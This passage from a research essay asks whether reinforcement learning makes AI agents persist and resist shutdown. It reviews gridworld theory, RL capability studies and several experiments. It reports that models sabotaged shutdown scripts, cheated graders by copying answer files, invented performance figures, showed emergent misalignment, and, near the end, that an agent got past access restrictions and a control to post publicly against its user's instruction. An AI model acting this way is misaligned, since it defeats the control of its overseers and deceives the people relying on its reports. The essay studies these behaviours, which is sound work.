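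It holds only if interruptions occur during training and reduce the reward, and if the policy tries disabling the switch often enough for the updates to reinforce that behaviour. A large training run may not meet these conditions. On a small grid, an untrained agent will sometimes step on the button by accident. If developers delete every interrupted episode before updating, the comparison in the example becomes 42 without the button against 38 with it, and the updates favour leaving the button alone. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this deletion is also likely to introduce a bias. If supervisors mostly interrupt attempts that are going wrong, for instance, deleting those attempts makes risky behaviour look better than it is.

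### Long-term behaviour from an outer selection loop

A short horizon could be a simpler safeguard, because an agent with γ = 0 counts only its immediate reward and gains nothing by spending a step on disabling an off switch. Krakovna and Kramár's theorem also requires a high discount factor. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that giving the learner a low discount factor doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on a short horizon.

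Their agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. A learner with a discount factor of γ = 0 should therefore defect, even though constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained such learners with REINFORCE, and the learners almost always defected.

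They then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the step size. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the rewards and each learner's update rule had not changed. The outer loop compared learners by their reward at the end of each interval, and by then the cooperators were benefiting from their earlier moves.

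The effect appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperation is correlated with higher reward. A control experiment isolated this second cause by running Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. From a specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating, but every run from the ordinary start learned to defect.

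To counter this, they moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of cooperating. This nearly removed the effect in the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation still occurred as much as 20% of the time with ten learners and replacement after every step. Moving the learners did not help in a simulated news service, where showing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones and changed who kept using the service. There, population-based training made click predictions accurate sooner, but it also sped up the changes in users' interests and in the mix of users.

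These results qualify the view that selection among runs is weak. Population-based training copies the weights of successful learners many times during a run, so its selection is much stronger than choosing the best of several finished models. Selection was also easy in the prisoner's dilemma because each policy was a single random number, so about half of the starting population already leaned towards cooperation. An outer loop could bring out shutdown avoidance in a large network only if some learners first showed it. The experiment did not include shutdown, so it supports only the claim that a short horizon in the update rule does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

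### Changing the reward instead of the algorithm

A more recent test tries to remove the incentive through the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds where stepping on a button makes the episode longer. Their reward function, called DReST, discounts the reward for repeatedly producing episodes of the same length. They measure the result with a quantity called Neutrality:

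$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l)$$

where L is the length of the episode. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0, and one that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores both on Neutrality and on a measure of how well they did their task.

This resembles the test of swapping rewards and retraining, because a different reward produced agents with no tendency to prolong their episodes. It suggests that, in these gridworlds, training can steer an agent away from persistence without making it useless. Gridworld episodes have only a few possible lengths, which developers can count and reward separately. Tests on language models have so far mostly measured the behaviour of finished systems. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes in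 its review of earlier work that some of these systems interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

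## Experiments on how far reinforcement learning moves a pretrained language model

The gridworld agents started from random weights, so their behavior around an off switch came from their training. A language model already has behaviors learned in pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, and an argument about the optimal policy applies to it only if reinforcement learning can move it far enough from there.

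### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers sometimes penalize that movement directly, with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed the resulting objective:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here x is a complete output, r(x) its reward, π₀ the pretrained model and β the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective is

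$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, or spreads it over several if they tie. Even perfect exploration would not prevent this collapse, because the plain objective gives no credit for variety.

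Suppose an output either shows a certain behaviour and earns 1, or doesn't and earns 0. The formula multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The best policy then shows the behaviour this often:

| Probability in the pretrained model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
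| 1 in a billion | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 45,000 | 33% |

These figures describe the optimum, so more computation or better exploration would not change them. The optimality step can therefore fail even for a perfect optimizer.

The formula also preserves the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours. Suppose a pretrained agent, when interrupted during a task, asks permission to continue 99 times for every time it carries on without asking. If both behaviours earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the 99 to 1 ratio. If carrying on earns 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the ratio drops to about 36 to 1.

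How well this describes real training is less clear. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 analysis of how to use language models safely, notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL distance.

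### Does reward training add abilities?

Some recent recipes use no penalty, so the starting model can matter only through what the model samples and when the run ends. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters for mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it within 128 attempts, since 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92.

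Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. For example, suppose the pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one to 60% and lowers the other to 0.1%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, while pass@128 falls from 92% to 56%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families. Most of the models they examined came from other groups, but they also trained one themselves, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection.

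| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 competition problems, a Qwen model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the pretrained model limits what the trained model can solve.

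The decline is less uniform than that conclusion implies. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six reinforcement-learning algorithms tested scored slightly above the pretrained model's 96.2% at 256 attempts, and one also scored slightly higher on the harder problems. Part of the evidence that the trained model's reasoning already lay within the pretrained model's range is an analysis of only two problems.

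A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The group read the reasoning behind rare successes and judged most of it valid. In one lucky case, the pretrained model had to find how many of 900 residents owned four particular things. After attempts that led to a negative number of people and then a contradiction, it gave 73, the correct answer. But its last attempt used 1,924 for a sum that is really 2,024 and 805 for one that is really 905, and the two errors cancelled. Large-k scores in mathematics therefore include some lucky answers. These are much less likely in programming, where an answer must pass a whole set of tests, and the programming results showed the same trend.

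Hard problems gain little largely because training samples few attempts at each one. These runs took eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no success to learn from, compared with 52% of groups of 32. When training used 32 attempts, coverage at high k improved slightly but stayed below the pretrained model's.

Yue and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By the formula, a β this small multiplies the odds of a rewarded behaviour by e¹⁰⁰⁰, though the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. The optimum would then be almost independent of the starting model, so the dependence they measured has to come from finite training on the model's own samples.

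Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, by contrast raised a Qwen model's scores at every k. The small network was evidently capable of more than training on its own attempts had produced.

The change can still be large in practice. Pass@256 measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, but users see what it usually does, and its usual success rate on the training problems more than quadrupled.

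### Learning to combine old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that pass@k can't reveal new skills on tasks where the pretrained model already does well. They invented 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts each letter in brackets, so "aab" becomes "«a»«a»«b»". The order of the functions matters, because adding the brackets first leaves no repeated neighbours to remove.

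An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta first learned the individual functions. It then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that showed only the function names, with a reward of 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise. The tests used combinations of functions that the model had not seen in this second stage.

- After training on single functions, the model scored about 90% on those but close to zero on combinations of three or more.
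- After training on pairs, it scored about 30% on combinations of three, up from about 5%, and 15% on combinations of four, up from 1%.
- Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct answers, produced almost no gain on combinations of three, although it used the same pairs.

The skill also carried over to a different number puzzle, once the model knew that puzzle's basic operations. The gains were largest on problems the model had failed before reinforcement learning, even with many attempts, so more frequent sampling of solutions it could already produce does not explain them well.

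Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reached a similar result with more control, because they also chose the pretraining data. Their network learned elementary rules for rewriting strings of symbols in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this training, it solved problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early, but its gains then levelled off.

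Other experiments show limits to this. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually failed at problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new kind of solution. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

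*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile. It used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems, which extended a model's ability to longer chains only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model didn't improve at all, though it knew the individual steps. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model could already combine steps to some extent. It had been pretrained on ordinary text and code, and even when its further training covered only single functions, it solved some of the two-function problems, though fewer than a quarter. The two experiments may therefore differ mainly in whether each one's model ever solved a problem and received a reward.

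### How much has to be there beforehand

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to settle the dispute by training small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. Each problem required 2 to 10 operations, and a solution counted only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses. They then trained the models further with GRPO on problems of different lengths.

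On problems within the original range, single-attempt accuracy rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The gains appeared both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues call the range it could occasionally solve the model's edge of competence. They also point to ProRL, another 2025 study, which found gains on artificial reasoning tasks that the pretrained models handled badly.

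Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results to standard mathematics and programming tasks, which pretraining covers so well that they leave little room for improvement. This explanation fits MATH500 but not the harder problems that Yue and colleagues used in training, a third of which remained unsolved after 256 attempts. Those problems may have failed Zhang and colleagues' other requirement, that tasks be easy enough to generate some reward.

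Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of stories that used the same arithmetic in a different setting. These stories needed only two operations each. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the new setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The model mostly copied solution patterns from the familiar setting on short problems and produced more new patterns on long ones. The threshold may differ for other models, but in this experiment a small difference in pretraining data determined whether reinforcement learning could transfer the skill.

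Developers can supply such material deliberately through mid-training, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model still learns to predict text, but from data closer to the target tasks. Mid-training raised performance on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with using the same computation for reinforcement learning alone. Combining it with light reinforcement learning worked best for single attempts on moderately harder problems, and combining it with heavy reinforcement learning worked best for the hardest. Any records of agents at work that a developer adds during mid-training become part of the model's starting point for reinforcement learning.

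### Improvement without informative rewards

A model can change during reinforcement learning for reasons other than what the reward measured. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model specialized in mathematics with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards were based on correct answers. Some rewards for wrong answers also raised the score. The effect occurred only in certain models. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only when rewards were based on correct answers.

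If rewards are random, the ordinary policy-gradient update averages to zero, so the gain must come from something else. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the clipping rule in GRPO, which can make already common behaviors more common. Suppose the rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because even a probability of 1 is an increase of only 11%.

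The habit was writing code to answer math problems, which was associated with higher accuracy in this model. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to over 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change the variety of a model's outputs.

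Memorization may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to contamination, meaning that test problems also appeared in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on spurious rewards can activate memorized answers. Neither explanation requires the model to learn anything from the reward.

This undermines arguments that treat an increase in planning or persistence during reinforcement learning as evidence that reward selected for the trait. A control run with random rewards, from the same starting model, would show how much of the increase the reward explains. The premise that training moves a policy toward higher return was true of the Qwen model, but only because a behavior it already had happened to earn reward.

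### How much an episode can teach

A calculation of how much information training provides seems to show that reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning, as the essay *bits per sample* points out, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive only a single pass or fail.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts an upper limit on the information that rewards can supply during reinforcement learning. The reward enters a REINFORCE update only through the advantage, and a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each could therefore supply at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, made about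 5.3 million attempts, for a limit of about 5.3 million bits.

The practical prediction was that a very small set of parameters could store everything that reinforcement learning teaches. The company tested LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The smallest version, which has about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, matched training the entire network on mathematics problems. Models trained this way also developed the same habits, such as backtracking and checking their own work.

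An attempt provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it provides about 0.08 bits, and at one in a million, about 0.00002. At the one-in-a-million rate, DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would provide about 114 bits in total.

But a few bits can change behaviour a lot. Turning a one-in-a-thousand behaviour into an even chance takes about 10 bits, and doing the same for a one-in-a-billion behaviour takes about 30. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of the many bits from pretraining concern incidental details of text. This would explain why some models improve sharply within ten training steps and why imitating their own successful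 answers works less well. The essay accepts the bit count and concludes that reinforcement learning can only refine a model that already succeeds fairly often, and that developers currently make up for poor exploration with better mid-training data.

The bit count, then, limits how many separate things a run can teach, not how strongly it can change one of them. For a single trait, the tighter constraint is whether the model shows it often enough to receive any reward for it. That depends on the number of attempts, which differs greatly between published runs:

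| Run | Attempts | Expected appearances of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, mathematics | 320,000 | 0.3 |
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | 460,800 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 5 |
| Reflection Team's Beam model | over 100 million | over 100 |

The last column assumes that the behaviour could occur in every attempt. Beam's run had over 200 times as many attempts as the run Yue and colleagues used to measure coverage, so the decline they saw over 450 steps is weak evidence about runs as large as Beam's. But more attempts do not guarantee wider coverage, because the updates that reinforce one rare success may suppress others.

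The number of attempts is also an incomplete measure of scale, because the computation required depends on how many tokens each attempt takes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that laboratories usually don't publish that figure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a token in reinforcement learning takes about as much computation as 1.7 tokens of ordinary training. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 100 million attempts would take about as much computation as pretraining the same model on 1.7 trillion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the equivalent would be 17 trillion tokens, more than the whole pretraining run of the K2-Horizon model.

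### Traits that are common, rare or absent at the start

It is easiest to argue that a model will have a trait after reinforcement learning when the pretrained model already has it. Written planning is one example, since the Qwen model that noticed an impossible number of residents and tried again had received no reward training. When such reasoning improves results, reinforcement learning can make it much more frequent within a few hundred steps, so the argument that planning earns reward is right about the direction of change. When a pretrained habit doesn't affect reward, it may persist or even grow. Retrying after an error is likely to be common too, but a model that retries a failed command won't necessarily resist a person who tells it to stop.

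For a rare trait, the outcome depends on how often its situation comes up. Suppose something interrupts the agent in 1.6 million training attempts, arranged in groups of 16, and working around the interruption earns more reward. If the starting model does this once in 1,000 attempts, about 1,600 groups will contain an example. If it does so once in a million, only one or two will. The trait could then be almost as rare at the end of the run as at the start, although the policy that maximizes reward would work around every interruption. A KL penalty could keep the trait rare even if training continued indefinitely.

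It is hard to establish that a language model lacks a trait, because the model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability. In practice, a trait is absent when no feasible number of samples contains it. Even then, its parts may be familiar to the model. Disabling a shutdown script, for example, involves listing files, reading one and editing it, which a coding model does constantly. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine three and four operations from rewards for combining two. If something similar holds for agents, rewards for short workarounds could lead to longer ones that the pretrained model never produced in testing. The failures in *Select and Improve* show that this does not always happen, even when a model has every part.

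Pretrained models already have thoughts about reward, as Alex Turner recognized in his 2025 note on pretraining. The set of traits a model lacks can also change during development, because mid-training data can make it possible for reward to reinforce a trait that it could not have reinforced before.

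## Persistence and reward-seeking observed in trained language models

The strongest language models now routinely complete long chains of actions, at least when a program can check the result. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

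*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates, which rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

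Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contain a systematic error, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

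METR published an assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI completes in real research work are much shorter than the benchmark suggests.

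The pattern fits the view that reinforcement learning produced much of the gain, since reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to tasks whose answers a program can check. But those tasks are also the easiest to measure. METR tests finished models and chooses a scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) for each one, so the chart can't separate the effect of reward from that of pretraining or scaffolding. A long time horizon also does not show how a model responds when someone interrupts it.

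### Checkpoints from one training run

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a test of whether language models pursue subgoals that help with almost any goal. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The paper uses the test to compare models trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. Such a comparison can show that the models differ, but not why, because finished models usually also differ in their pretraining data, size and other training.

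Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided most of this problem by running the same test on 16 checkpoints of one model. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish copies from different points in training. After pretraining, the model learned from demonstrations, then from direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and finally from reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks its answers. GPT-4o scored each test answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

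| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After demonstrations | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

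Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise in instrumental answers followed by a fall. Most of the rise happened in preference training, before any program checked an answer. The count peaked at step 200, only six answers higher than when reinforcement learning began, and the neighbouring checkpoints, at steps 175 and 275, had 26 and 29 instrumental answers. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the peak may be noise. The fall is better supported. The final model gave 20 fewer instrumental answers than there were when reinforcement learning began, and the two judges agreed on 88% of its answers. The drop from the demonstration stage to the final model is statistically significant, although the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224.

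The team also checked whether the wording of the tasks could explain the result, since 41 of the 76 describe the situation in openly harmful terms. Wording and framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and the difference between the demonstration stage and the final model remained after the team removed the part of the scores that predicted harmful wording. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, the figure also fell, from 35.5% after demonstrations to 22.4% at the end.

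Of the studies of instrumental behaviour in language models discussed here, this one best separates the effects of reinforcement learning from those of earlier training. Every checkpoint has the same pretraining, test and system prompt, and the model writes single answers without a scaffold. The study does not separate the effect of the reward from the other effects of running reinforcement learning, which would take a control run with random rewards. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer could also explain part of the fall, if later checkpoints reasoned for longer and reached the limit.

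The result counts against the looser claim that more reinforcement learning of any kind makes a model more inclined to preserve itself. It does not refute the argument for persistence, because avoiding shutdown brings no extra reward on maths problems that nobody interrupts. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training narrows a model's behaviour around the reasoning that the checking program rewards.

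### Reward hacking before and after reinforcement learning

Training can reinforce reward hacking more directly, because a trick that fools the checker can earn reward whenever the model tries it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. One task was to extract certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file used by the grader that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps.

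The rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly on demonstrations and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning. The tasks, tools and instructions were identical, so the gap between the two models must come from their post-training.

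Thaman says this is not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differed in more than one way. The benchmark also gives no shortcut rate for the pretrained model that both started from. If that model took shortcuts 10% of the time, the demonstrations would have removed most of this behavior and reinforcement learning would have added only a little. If its rate was near zero, reinforcement learning would account for almost all of the difference.

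Removing the shortcuts from the environment reduced the rate of cheating by 88% without lowering the models' success. Models that had almost never cheated did so more often on harder versions of the tasks. In 72% of the episodes with a shortcut, the model wrote out a justification. In one, R1-Zero invented performance figures for a model it was supposed to train and explained that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

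Finding a suitable starting model has become difficult because a newer model may already have learned to hack, or not to hack, before an experiment begins. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the training of leading commercial models is secret and usually includes reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore uses open models from late 2024, the last generation before such training became standard.

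*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer to the experiment of changing the reward and retraining from the same starting point. It uses two models with different character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. It compares reinforcement learning on tasks where hacking increases the reward with ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One of its evaluations, ImpossibleBench, uses programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating.

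Both models rarely cheated before reinforcement learning. After training that rewarded hacking, the model with assigned rules cheated on 52% of the problems in one part of ImpossibleBench, and the model with value-grounded rules cheated on 13%. After ordinary coding training, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, respectively. On the other part, which uses larger software projects, ordinary training reduced cheating to below its original level in both models. Reinforcement learning on code therefore produced little cheating of this kind unless it rewarded hacking, and even then the model's earlier character training made a fourfold difference.

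Ordinary coding training still had some unwanted effects. On another test of reward hacking, it raised the rate from 23% to 30% for the model with assigned rules. On a test of lying, it raised the rate from 18.6% to 25.2% for that model and from 18.2% to 22.7% for the other model. These changes are small, but they occurred even though the training tasks were not deliberately hackable. The arguments from optimal policies do not explain them, because coding tasks do not reward lying in conversation.

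Learned cheating may also spread to other behaviour. Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), using coding environments where models work with tools. As Thaman summarizes it, a model that learned to hack its reward there could show broader misalignment in some evaluations. It sometimes pretended to accept its training goals or acted in ways that resembled sabotage, and certain countermeasures reduced these effects. If the finding holds more widely, a model could acquire habits that never earned reward because what it learned from text links them to a habit that did. The optimality step would miss such traits, since they are not needed to obtain the highest return.

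### Shutdown tests

In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models resist being shut down. The models solved a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the script, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Some other models resisted less often. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for the remaining twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

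Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded with *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They rebuilt the test and varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 1,000 episodes of each version:

| Version of the test | Share of episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of the shutdown | 7% |
| Notice that a shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
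| Explicit statement that the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The model counted as compliant only if its next action was the request that would shut it down, so an attempt to save its answers first counted as a failure. The 7% therefore overstates resistance compared with Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in over 500 episodes each. A perfect record over 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team does not claim that its instructions would work everywhere.

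Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that Gemini's resistance to shutdown came from conflicting instructions, and the model's written reasoning supports this. In the version with advance notice, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or keep its progress. In 89% of those episodes, it also questioned in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a weak preference for survival.

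Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and found that they reduced resistance without eliminating it. The DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. Palisade has since said that it never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and that it agrees with Nanda that a drive to complete the task explains much of it. It also points out that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any single behaviour, while it found the resistance in roughly the second setup it tried.

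In the comments on the DeepMind post, a commenter and one of the investigators also disagreed about what would count as evidence for instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what the thesis predicts, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs this reasoning. He expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train on longer tasks. The investigator distinguished a narrow form, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would stop the task at hand, from a general form, in which reinforcement learning has made the model seek to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow form, along with ordinary instruction-following, fully explains the results. The commenter answered that a model only needs to think harder to see that the same reasoning applies to many other tasks.

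The argument for persistence requires only that a system may avoid interruption in order to finish its task, which is also all that the off-switch gridworld showed. The control in which shutdown came after the task fits this account, since a model that has finished has nothing more to gain by continuing. The exchange therefore weakens the case for a survival drive, but not the case that a model trying to finish a task may work around an interruption when its instructions are ambiguous.

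These tests vary the prompt while keeping the model fixed, so they isolate the effect of wording but don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of reward. Training to follow instructions could also contribute, since "solve these problems" is an instruction.

### Long-running agents in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, summer 2026) describes how an internal model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, behaved on real systems. The model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post results only to an internal channel, but the contest's instructions called for a public post. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems'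 private solutions, worked around a control that had stopped it, and said openly that it was doing so.

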